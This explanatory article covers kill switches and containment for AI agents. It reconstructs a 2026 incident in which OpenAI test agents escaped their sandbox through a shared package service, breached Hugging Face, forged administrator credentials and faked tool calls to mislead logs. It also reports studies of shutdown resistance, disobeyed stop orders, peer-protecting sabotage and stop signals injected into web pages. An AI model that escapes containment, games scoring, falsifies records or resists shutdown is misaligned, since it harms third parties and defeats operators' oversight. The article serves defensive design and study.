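# Kill switches and containment for AI agents: hardware, keys and revocation

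## What does a kill switch for an AI agent have to stop?

A kill switch is a control that shuts a machine down at once in an emergency. On a factory floor, it is often a red button that cuts the power to a press or conveyor. An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it carry out actions over many steps, such as answering emails, changing customer records or paying invoices. A kill switch for an agent is any mechanism an authorised party can use to end the agent's ability to act. Kill switches are part of containment, the wider practice of limiting what an agent can reach, before or during an emergency, whether or not it is still running.

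Interest in AI kill switches rose sharply in 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act the same month, and several security companies now sell products under similar names. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) describes a scale that starts with the button beside an escalator, where anyone can see the hazard and one press halts the steps. Perez puts AI agents at the far end, partly because a stop at one point may leave the activity running at another. Much of the difficulty in stopping an agent arises because it consists of several things in several places.

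### The parts of an agent

Suppose an agent checks suppliers' invoices and pays the correct ones. Its model is a large language model, a program trained on text, which receives the invoice and produces the next step in words. The model cannot make the payment itself, so it needs a harness, the software that connects it to tools, files and accounts. The harness carries out the model's requests and feeds the results back to it, and the cycle repeats. The tools here are the accounts database, the email system and the bank's payment service. Each requires a credential, which is a password, token or certificate that a service accepts as proof of permission. All these parts communicate over a network and run on computing hardware, usually on more than one company's machines. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies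 from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, adds that some agents can create sub-agents to take on parts of a task.

An operator can intervene at any of these parts. If the operator cuts off the model, the agent can't choose its next step, but the harness keeps running and can call a different model. In *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, a USA TODAY report, the law professor Thinh Nguyen compares the model to an actor and the harness to the stage and script, so if one actor drops out, an understudy goes on. He estimates that a harness takes 20 to 30 lines of code, which fits a bare loop better than a commercial product. Switching models requires an account with a second supplier and a network route to it, so an operator who has closed off both has blocked this particular escape.

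Ending the harness's process stops the loop, so that copy of the agent makes no more tool calls. But it doesn't cancel requests already sent, and cloud platforms often restart a program that has exited. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* describes a product from the security company CrowdStrike that separates three actions: stopping the agent, keeping it from relaunching on that machine or group of machines, and barring it from the company network. At launch, the product could stop an agent only at a gateway that the agent's traffic passes through, and a version for the machine itself was still to come. These are the vendor's claims, but it makes sense to separate the three actions.

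Disabling one tool stops only the actions that depend on it. With the payment service switched off, the invoice agent can still send emails and edit records, and it may still get a payment made, for instance by emailing a clerk to request it.

Withdrawing a credential stops more, because every service that checks it will then refuse the agent. But the Australian Signals Directorate warns in its guidance of systems that check permission only once, at start-up, and then rely on a stale "allow" decision. An agent also tends to hold more credentials than its owner remembers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations in August to count four kinds: API keys (passwords for programs), OAuth grants (permission for one application to act inside another), SSH keys (which open a remote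 machine's command line) and sessions that are already logged in.

Under the same advice, operators should be able to halt autonomous activity immediately, if necessary by restricting the agent's network access and its link to the machines that run the model. Blocking the network path cuts the agent off from both its tools and its model. But the agent's process keeps running on its own machine, and so does any work that an outside service has already accepted.

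Another option is to cut the power. Michael Vermeer of RAND, a research organisation, told USA TODAY that doing this in a single building or data centre "could be trivially easy". It also stops every other job in the building. The harness and the model often run on different machines, and neither machine is the bank's. AI systems also run across many data centres, with backup systems designed to keep work going through an outage (The Indian Express, 2026).

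### Credentials, signatures, control planes and failure modes

Many credentials work for anyone who holds them. If an agent passes a copy to a sub-agent, the sub-agent gets the same access. More often, delegation, in which one agent passes part of its permission to another agent, task or service, produces a new credential with narrower powers. That is safer, but it gives the operator one more credential to find in an emergency.

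A digital signature lets a machine check who sent an order and whether it was altered on the way. The sender uses a secret key to compute a short code from the message, and the receiver uses a matching public key to check that the code was made with that secret key for exactly that message. If even one character has changed, the check fails. Stop orders need signatures because an attacker could use a forged one to shut agents down, and a forged "resume" might do more harm by restarting an agent that had been stopped. A signature does not show that an order is new, so the receiver must also check a date or serial number. Otherwise, an attacker could record a genuine "resume" and send it again a week later.

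The control plane is the part of a computer system through which operators decide what runs and with which permissions. The data plane carries out the work itself. A company uses the control plane to start a cloud machine, issue a credential or delete an account. When its agent reads an invoice, that work happens in the data plane. Many kill switches work by sending an instruction to a control plane, so they share its weaknesses, and an intruder who controls it may also control the switch.

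A fail-closed agent stops when it loses contact with its controller, while a fail-open agent carries on. Anyone who can cut the link can therefore disable the kill switch on a fail-open agent, or shut down a business that relies on fail-closed ones. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance recommends that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, and also that they keep partial functions when something breaks. Both recommendations are reasonable, but they conflict. An invoice agent can stand idle for an afternoon without much harm, but not every agent can.

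### Grades of intervention

According to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, the AI Kill Switch Act would have developers throttle, suspend or shut down a dangerous system. An operator with one misbehaving agent can choose from more graduated steps, which the table lists from mildest to most severe. The last two columns are based on how computers store data, and particular products will differ.

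| Grade | What the operator does | Can the operator reverse it? | Does evidence survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle | Limits how many calls the agent can make in a given time | Yes, at once | Yes, but the agent is still running and may overwrite some of it |
| Pause | Freezes the process where it stands | Yes, though logins and deadlines may lapse meanwhile | Yes, including working memory, while the machine stays on |
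| Revoke one permission | Makes one credential or tool unusable | Usually, by issuing a new credential | Yes, but the agent can still alter whatever else it can reach |
| Quarantine | Cuts the agent off from networks and tools and leaves its state intact | Yes, by reconnecting it after inspection | Yes, including working memory and unfinished tasks |
| Terminate | Ends the process | Only by a fresh start; unsaved work is gone | Logs and saved files remain; working memory does not |
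| Cut power | Switches off the machine and everything on it | Power returns, but interrupted writes may have damaged data | Only what had already reached a disk or another machine |

Severity here means severity for the operator, which is a poor guide to how thoroughly the agent has stopped. An operator who terminates an agent but leaves its credentials valid in another process has contained it less thoroughly than one who quarantines it and revokes them. Termination also destroys the working memory that might have helped explain what went wrong, which is a good reason to quarantine first when there is time.

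Logs are safe only if the agent cannot write to them. In one scenario in the Australian Signals Directorate guidance, an agent that installs software patches can write almost anywhere on the company's devices. A malicious insider tells it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The guidance therefore recommends running agents in enclaves without write access to logs.

JetStream Security says that its kill switch shuts off a single agent, that the action can be undone and that the system keeps a timestamped record, according to Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* (2026). Undoing the shutdown restores the agent's access, but it doesn't reverse payments the agent sent or changes it made to customer records before the stop.

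### A company with 2,000 agents

The invoice agent might be one of 2,000 that a company runs across three cloud services. If each agent makes five tool calls a second, the fleet (all the agents that one operator runs, on any machine or service) makes 10,000 calls a second, or 600,000 in the minute it might take someone to read an alert and find the right screen. Some of the agents also hand work to others.

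At 2:00 an invoice agent sends the bank a payment order for release at 2:10. It also delegates a job to a second agent on a different cloud service, which receives its own credential to collect missing paperwork from a supplier. At 2:05 an operator sees that the invoice agent is paying a fraudster and ends its process. The dashboard shows that the process has ended. The payment still leaves at 2:10, because the bank accepted the order while the permission was valid and no later step checks the permission again. The second agent also keeps working, because nobody has revoked its credential.

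*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a controller that receives a successful reply to its cancellation request, revokes the original token and sees the local process exit. Even then, a queued message can turn a reservation into a completed transaction. The successful reply means only that some endpoint accepted or attempted the request. MCP and A2A, two widely used protocols that connect agents to tools and to one another, treat cancellation as cooperative and do not guarantee that the underlying work has stopped. Revoking a token blocks that token, but other credentials derived from it may survive, as may work that a service accepted earlier. In the paper's test runs that relied on cancellation alone, an action that was already scheduled still took effect. The tests were built to expose this fault, so they show that it can happen but not how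 often.

One fix is to revoke everything that descends from the invoice agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a legal and technical architecture for agents' authority in which revocation invalidates every derived credential, including those of sub-agents further down the chain. That would cancel the second agent's credential but might not stop the payment. Zhu and Wang object that it can also stop too much. Suppose the paperwork agent also works for the payroll department under a separate, valid permission. Shutting it down halts payroll's work, but leaving it running may let it keep using the invoice agent's authority. The operator therefore has to know which permission each piece of work rests on, and proving afterwards that none of the revoked authority remains is even harder.

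### One agent, one fleet, every copy of a model

People arguing about kill switches often have different tasks in mind, the smallest of which is stopping a single agent. To do that, the operator must be able to tell the agent from the others, which is why the Australian Signals Directorate guidance calls for each agent to have its own identity and keys. If twenty agents share one API key, the operator can't revoke it for one without revoking it for the other nineteen.

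To stop a fleet of agents, a company mainly needs to know which agents it has and be able to reach them all. The company with 2,000 agents has to work through three cloud services, each with its own control plane, and it cannot send a stop order to an agent that nobody listed. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises firms to take inventory, divide their agents into small groups, give each workload an identity and use the cloud service's existing controls to revoke access. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance adds a registry that the operator regularly compares with the agents actually running, and a rule that denies access to any agent or key missing from it. If the services enforce that rule, a forgotten agent loses its access by default.

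Stopping every copy of a model is a different task, and there was a partial example in June 2026. Perez recounts that on June 12 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access to Fable 5 did not return until July 1. A supplier can evidently switch off a model it serves from machines it controls, but this stop was indiscriminate. Had the 2,000 agents been running on Fable 5, all of them would have lost their model at once, including the well-behaved ones. The fraudulent payment would still have gone out at 2:10, and any harness with an account at another supplier could have carried on.

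A supplier can shut down only the copies of a model that it serves. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy. "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down," Charlotte Wilson of the security firm Check Point told ITPro. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security, who spoke to IT Brew, calls a universal switch "near impossible" and likens it to shutting down the internet worldwide. Nguyen goes further and says that only shutting down the whole internet could guarantee a stop. That could be true only of a harness that has spread to machines nobody can identify. The company with 2,000 agents can still act, because it holds the cloud accounts, can require every agent to register, and can telephone the bank before 2:10.

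## What happened when OpenAI had to stop its own agents in 2026?

OpenAI had more control over its agents in July 2026 than most companies would, because it had built the models and ran the environment they worked in. But the alert that led OpenAI to stop the agents came eleven and a half days after they reached the internet, and in that time they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report of August 26 gives times for the main events, so readers can compare each decision to stop the agents with what the agents were doing. OpenAI is the only source for most of what happened inside the company.

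The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct access to the internet. To install software, the agents shared Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted and that could reach the internet. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They discovered that they could leave one another messages in Artifactory, and later that they could use it to get past their isolation.

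The best independent count of the agents involved comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The researchers worked at OpenAI for six days on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. They report that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and that roughly 1,200 of these used the main message board between July 8 and July 13. Those agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial one. The counts are approximate because the researchers relied on AI agents to read most of the transcripts. Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response to the incident.

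### The June alert and the July 5 shutdown

In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. On June 26, agents gained administrator access to Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw the agents using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way into other systems. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run, but OpenAI does not say why.

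The agents carried on for another week, until their traffic overloaded Artifactory late on July 4. While restoring the service on July 5, responders found an unauthorised administrator account and opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC. They took Artifactory offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version came online at 01:16 on July 6. OpenAI blocked the route agents had used to become administrators and removed a shared credential from new jobs. It restarted its cyber evaluations on July 7.

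An agent reached a public website at 00:06 on July 8, when the rebuilt service had been online for 46 hours and 50 minutes. By that afternoon, agents had also set up a new message board.

### How Hugging Face contained the intrusion

On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had exposed on the internet and shared them on the board. Agents extracted the first secrets from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 on Saturday, July 11, and ran their first commands there that afternoon. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

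Hugging Face found the intrusion with a system that uses language models to sort security alerts. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company then closed the weaknesses that had let the attacker in, rebuilt the affected machines, revoked and replaced the stolen credentials, and began replacing others as a precaution. It also changed its alerting so that serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend may have slowed its response.

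According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13. The attack had already weakened considerably by then. Many agent runs had ended at the same moment around the start of July 12, including those of every central coordinator that Wijk and colleagues had identified. Wijk and colleagues do not know why. Hugging Face's containment did remove the agents' access, but it was not the only reason the attack ended.

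Hugging Face also could not stop the agents, which were running on OpenAI's machines. When it published its account on July 16, it still did not know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents had turned back to OpenAI's own systems.

The damage could have been worse. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, quoted by Fortune (2026), said that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to a cloud service, they used a setting that only simulates the result. The agents chose this setting without either company requiring it.

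### The stop on July 19 and 20

At 12:03 on Sunday, July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts linked to Artifactory. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, and in the meantime the agents extended their access. At 14:43 they read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from OpenAI's store, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. By 15:59 they controlled one of the machines running the sandboxes, and at 16:48 they created another administrator account.

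Early on July 20, responders shut down six workloads that the agents had started, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that the agents used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that they had created. OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym from running, cut off the research sandboxes' outbound network access, and later removed Artifactory from that environment.

The same day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this is how OpenAI learned its own agents were behind the breach.

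Shutting down the models took longer. By July 23, OpenAI's teams reported shutting down all work that used that family of research models. On July 25, the company stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. On July 29, it shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model) that it had not identified earlier.

The table gives the main intervals, calculated from the times in OpenAI's report. All times are UTC.

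| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Staff advise against a stop, June 27 | OpenAI takes Artifactory offline, July 5 | 8 days |
| Rebuilt Artifactory comes online, July 6, 01:16 | Agents reach the internet again, July 8, 00:06 | 46 hours 50 minutes |
| Agents reach the internet again, July 8, 00:06 | Agents extract the first Hugging Face secrets, July 11, 04:38 | 3 days 4 hours 32 minutes |
| Agents reach the internet again, July 8, 00:06 | OpenAI's monitoring tool raises an alert, July 19, 12:03 | 11 days 11 hours 57 minutes |
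| OpenAI's monitoring tool raises an alert, July 19, 12:03 | Responders begin stopping the runs, July 19, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Responders begin stopping the runs, July 19 | OpenAI shuts down the last known checkpoint, July 29 | 10 days |

### Four failures

After the July 7 restart, OpenAI's agents were online for more than eleven days before the company detected what they were doing. OpenAI had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not use it on every run that involved tools. OpenAI claims that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved the software using what it learned from this incident, so the claim is weak evidence of how well the software would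 catch a different one.

The agents also worked on ways to falsify the record. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained faked tool calls, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The cases they found were small tests. OpenAI maintains that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The two findings may concern different logs, but a responder deciding whether to stop an agent would want to know which logs to trust.

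On June 27, by contrast, detection worked. Responders had traced a real alert to the right evaluation, but they didn't recommend a stop, though they could have. OpenAI now plans to define who may pause an activity, isolate a system or approve a restart, which suggests that these powers were not clear enough in June. Its new procedure also makes stopping the default. If responders can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert from the reasoning monitor is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had already described this rule as part of the company's current monitoring.

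The July 19 alert came from a different tool, but the same deadline would have expired at 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. The rule should have led to a pause on June 27, because the alert was real. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers an alert.

OpenAI revoked the credentials that agents were using on July 5, but Artifactory still accepted some requests that carried no credential, and agents used these to build their new message board. On July 9 the service also issued anonymous access tokens that were valid for a year. On July 13 agents stole the secret key that Artifactory used to sign its credentials. Six days later, agents running on a different model found the key material in Artifactory's storage and made themselves new administrator credentials. Anyone who has the signing key can replace revoked credentials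 with new ones, so the operator has to replace the key as well.

Ending each agent's process would have left some of the agents' work in place. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents set up small programs that sent information to the message board after their own runs had ended. New agents could also use the board to pick up stolen credentials and techniques from earlier ones.

OpenAI's decision to restart on July 7 is the hardest to defend. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI concedes that it had not yet understood what the message board and the unintended internet access meant for containment. The leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the board, although one team had seen it in May and responders had noticed it in June. OpenAI had kept Artifactory's storage, so evidence was available before the restart. The company fixed the weakness it had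 found and brought back the same research model, which it had trained while earlier agents were using Artifactory to communicate and get online. OpenAI later found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common during part of that training, a tendency that blocking one route did not address.

The agents' motive was not obvious, even with the evidence in hand. Hugging Face concluded that they wanted to steal the test's solutions, according to a summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mostly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. Before July 7, OpenAI needed to know only that agents could communicate and reach the internet, whatever their motive, and people inside the company had already seen agents do both.

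### What a hardware kill switch would have changed

A hardware kill switch relies on equipment that the agents' own machines don't control. It would not have changed the decision on June 27, when staff saw the problem and advised against a stop. A more drastic switch might have made them more reluctant if using it meant halting other research on the same machines. A switch also would not have detected the agents between July 8 and July 19. Hardware on the network path can inspect traffic, but then it is working as a monitor, and someone still has to decide what traffic should trigger a stop.

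The events of July 19 make the strongest case for separate hardware. By that afternoon the agents had administrator control of the cluster, the group of machines that ran the research environment, and they held credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. They might have been able to interfere with a stop order sent through those systems. A hardware switch that the cluster's credentials could not control would have let responders stop the machines even if the agents had blocked every software command. OpenAI similarly concludes in its report that companies should use several independent controls and assume that models may attack the controls themselves.

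OpenAI does not report any agent resisting the shutdown, and its responders stopped the runs with ordinary tools. Most of the delay on July 19 came before responders began stopping the runs. Hardware controls might have shortened the hours that followed, because OpenAI was still developing a company-wide tool for halting evaluations by workload, agent or task. They would not have found the checkpoint that OpenAI missed until July 29.

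Cutting the power at OpenAI would also have left the agents' access to other companies' systems intact. They had stolen Hugging Face credentials, stored files in an account at another service and taken over a customer's sandbox at Modal, a cloud computing company. On Hugging Face's servers they had installed a program that checked for new instructions every five seconds. With the agents gone, the program would have received no new instructions, but it and the credentials would still have worked until someone removed them.

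An ordinary off switch would not have prevented the restart, because OpenAI itself chose to turn the evaluations back on. A switch that required a second group's approval to restart them might have helped, if that group had asked what the agents were doing on July 4 and waited for an answer.

### The September pause

OpenAI was more cautious after July. It immediately paused the use of its most advanced models in research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access, and reviewed each type of work before allowing it to resume. It later paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On August 18, OpenAI said many workloads involving Astra, its next major model, would remain paused until they met new security requirements.

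In September another research model escaped, using a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI responded by halting all training, evaluation and tool-using work on its most capable models. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), an AI-written summary of a report in The Verge, gives September 20 as the start of the halt, which fits OpenAI's statement that it lasted 11 days. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives September 2 as the date of the escape. If that is right, OpenAI took 18 days to pause the work.

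OpenAI announced on October 23 that it had resumed training and internal use of these models on October 1, with internet access barred during training. Before restarting, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environment. In a statement quoted by The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said the agents had escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated across boundaries that should have separated them. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

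This was a much better test than the one before the July 7 restart, but it also showed that agents could still get out after two months of security work. According to the statement in The Tribune, OpenAI found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. That does not rule out routes that are difficult to use or easy to notice. The assurance therefore depends heavily on the monitors, which have had weaknesses too. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had uncovered a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed every such flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations have not verified the repairs.

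## Why should a stop not depend on the agent's own software?

OpenAI's responders could still end the July runs with ordinary software commands, although the agents by then controlled the cluster they ran on. An operator can't count on that next time. The argument for a stop that the agent cannot influence goes like this:

1. An operator needs a kill switch when an agent is doing something the operator doesn't want, whether because of a mistake, a tendency it picked up in training or an attacker's instructions.
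2. An agent in that condition may also interfere with any software it can influence. That includes the model's own decisions, the harness, and whatever else the agent's credentials let it change.
3. A stop that runs through such software works only while the software behaves as the operator intended.
4. A stop of this kind is therefore least dependable in the cases it is for, and the operator needs at least one that works whatever the agent's software does.

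A misbehaving agent may not often interfere with its own controls. An invoice agent fooled by a fraudster, for example, will probably stop when its owner tells it to, so ordinary software stops are still useful. But they can fail even when the agent isn't hostile. A harness stuck in a loop may never read a stop message, even if the model would have obeyed it.

Some ways of stopping an agent depend on the agent more than others. An instruction to stop works only if the model follows it. A stop command inside the harness works only if the harness carries it out. A stop command to the operating system depends on neither, but it may fail if the agent has taken over the machine.

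### The reference monitor

Computer security faced the same problem by 1972, with people in place of agents. James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, dealt with computers that users with different security clearances shared. Anderson assumed that some users would write hostile programs, so the protection couldn't rely on those programs behaving well. He proposed a reference monitor, a part of the system that checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program, and refuses any that the user has no permission for. The system must invoke the monitor every time, no program may be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

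Controls inside an agent's harness tend to fall short of this. Suppose the company puts a check inside the invoice agent's payment tool. If the agent also has a command line, it can contact the bank without using the tool, and the check never runs. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) mentions a real case from the launch of Galileo Agent Control, a product that checks agents' actions from inside their own process. An agent in commercial use had got past a check on its output by taking the same action through a different tool.

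Tampering is also easy when the check and the agent share a process. In Python, which many harnesses use, code can replace the checking function with one that approves everything. A second large language model that watches the first may catch a good deal, but it isn't a reference monitor in Anderson's sense, because nobody can verify it by completely analysing its billions of parameters.

A reference monitor becomes a kill switch when the operator changes its rules so that it refuses everything. Requests already sent may still go through, but the agent can't start any new action that has to pass the monitor.

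### Asking an agent to stop

The simplest stop is a message telling the agent to stop, but it depends entirely on the model obeying. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* that OpenAI's models sometimes got round a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. According to BlueDot, which runs training programmes in AI safety, researchers at Google DeepMind replied that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour better than self-preservation. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* they point out that the written reasoning of Google's Gemini often included questions about whether the set-up was a trick, and whether the real puzzle was to deal with the shutdown notice and still finish the maths.

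They still consider the original result a legitimate concern, because small differences in wording can change what a model does. The cause matters less for a kill switch than for a theory of AI motives, because the agent keeps running whether it misreads the order or defies it.

Firmer instructions may not help either. Perez cites an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues moved the instruction to allow shutdown from the user's message to the system prompt, which holds standing instructions that rank above anything the user types. Most models became more likely to resist shutdown. Perez describes an instruction as "only another consideration the model weighs".

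In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a much larger scale. They inserted a stop request partway through recordings of agents doing software work and looked at what the model did next. Seven models each faced 150 tasks or recorded sessions, with six wordings of the request and ten positions for each, for 63,000 tests in total. When the models could check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from the real operator, they disobeyed 0.8%, 1.4% and 3.6% of requests on the three sets of tasks.

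The researchers also ran a smaller test without signatures, and another in which they planted fake stop requests in files and database results that the agent read while working. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks for agents.

| Model | Disobeyed a stop it could verify | Disobeyed a stop with no signature | Obeyed a fake stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
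| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without signatures, a model that readily obeys its operator also tends to obey an impostor. Gemini 3.1 Pro disobeyed few real requests but obeyed 26 of the 32 fake ones. Fable 5 obeyed only one fake request but ignored almost a quarter of the real ones. Signatures largely solve this problem for Fable 5, which disobeyed none of the requests it could verify on these tasks.

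Signatures don't make every model obey. In sessions recorded from real developers' work, 60.8% of the disobedient responses came after the model had confirmed that the signature was genuine. In one test, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". It treated a warning about its budget as a reason to finish quickly. An operator might not notice the disobedience. In 77% of the disobedient responses in the tests without signatures, the agent continued its task without refusing or asking for a delay.

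Even a low rate of disobedience matters in a large fleet. If each of 2,000 agents had a 0.3% chance of ignoring a stop order, the operator should expect six to keep running. If the agents behaved independently, the chance that all of them would stop would be 0.997^2000, or about 1 in 400. Agents that ran on the same model and received the same message wouldn't be independent, so the number that kept running might be zero or in the hundreds.

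These tests measured only how a model responded to a request. The researchers blocked any commands the models proposed, so the tests didn't establish whether an agent that agreed to stop would have stayed stopped. They also didn't cover whether an agent would try to prevent its operator from sending the order. All the tasks involved software, and agents in other jobs may behave better or worse.

### Stopping an agent through what it reads

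A company under attack from someone else's agent has even fewer ways to stop it. Hugging Face couldn't give OpenAI's agents a signed order in July because it didn't know whose they were, but it did control what they found on its servers. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park ran a test they call KILLBENCH to see whether a website could stop a malicious agent by putting a signal in a page the agent reads.

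Researchers gave web-browsing agents 550 harmful requests, such as collecting people's personal details or probing a site for weaknesses, worded in ways that might get past a model's refusals. The stop signal was always in the second page the agent opened. The researchers counted a success only if the agent halted as soon as it encountered the signal, before doing anything harmful.

Some agents refused the request before they reached the signal, so the main measure leaves those runs out. If 40 agents in 100 refuse by themselves and 30 of the other 60 halt at the signal, the halt rate is 50%. Lee and colleagues tried four signals:

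- a direct command to stop, in the style of a prompt injection (text that an attacker plants to redirect an agent)
- AutoGuard, a text that an automated search selected because it led models to conclude that their task was illegitimate
- a legal notice citing laws against computer misuse
- a string of characters that an optimisation program had chosen to provoke refusals.

They also put the signals in front of agents doing harmless tasks, using one model, GPT-5.2.

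| Signal in the page | Average halt rate for malicious agents | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 78.7% |
| Direct command | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| AutoGuard | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Legal notice | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Optimised string | 3.7% | 48.4% |

Results varied widely around these averages. AutoGuard halted 98.1% of runs by an agent that used Grok 4.3 and could read images. But when the agents' own instructions included an order to ignore stop signals in web pages, the rate fell to 16.4% for AutoGuard and 7.7% for the direct command. Anyone building a malicious agent can easily add such an instruction.

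Real websites would also do worse than these figures, because the test guaranteed that the agent saw the signal. Lee and colleagues ran each combination only once, so small differences, such as the one between AutoGuard and the direct command, mean little. The harm to legitimate agents is far too large to be due to chance. An agent that completes 78.7% of its work on an ordinary site but 0.8% on a protected one has effectively lost access to the protected site.

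A website owner with no other way to reach an attacker might still try this on a payment page or a bulk download, where false alarms would do less damage. An operator who controls the agent's credentials or network has better options.

### Agents that protect other agents

A company with thousands of agents might want another agent to watch them and shut down any that misbehave. In September 2026, Amelie Knecht and three colleagues published *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems*, a study of whether agents interfere when someone tries to shut down another agent. Financial Express reports that, across 17 models, agents interfered in 38.3% of runs, compared with 8.4% in control experiments. Sabotage was more common when the shutdown was harder to reverse and when more agents were involved. Telling the agents not to interfere reduced sabotage but didn't eliminate it.

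The sabotage rate depends heavily on circumstances. According to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), the agents had no task that a shutdown would have interrupted, and giving them an unrelated task almost eliminated the sabotage. Presenting shutdown as routine also reduced it considerably. So 38.3% isn't an estimate of how often a fleet of agents busy with tasks would sabotage a shutdown. The experiments took place in controlled environments and don't show that agents could defeat a well-designed shutdown mechanism.

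Other researchers have found a similar effect. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, the presence of a peer raised the rate of self-preservation from 1% to 43% for GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash. Some models complied fully, though, and GPT-4o is now old. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that models protected a peer in up to 99% of cases, most often when the peer had been cooperative.

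The numbers depend too much on the set-up to predict how a particular company's agents would behave, but they are a good reason not to make an agent the only thing that can stop other agents. The same caution applies to the records an operator uses to stop agents. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends recording everything each agent starts or delegates, and preventing the agents from changing the records or the shutdown controls. If an agent can delete the entry for a scheduled task, the operator may stop everything still on the list and miss that task.

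### The Unfireable Safety Kernel

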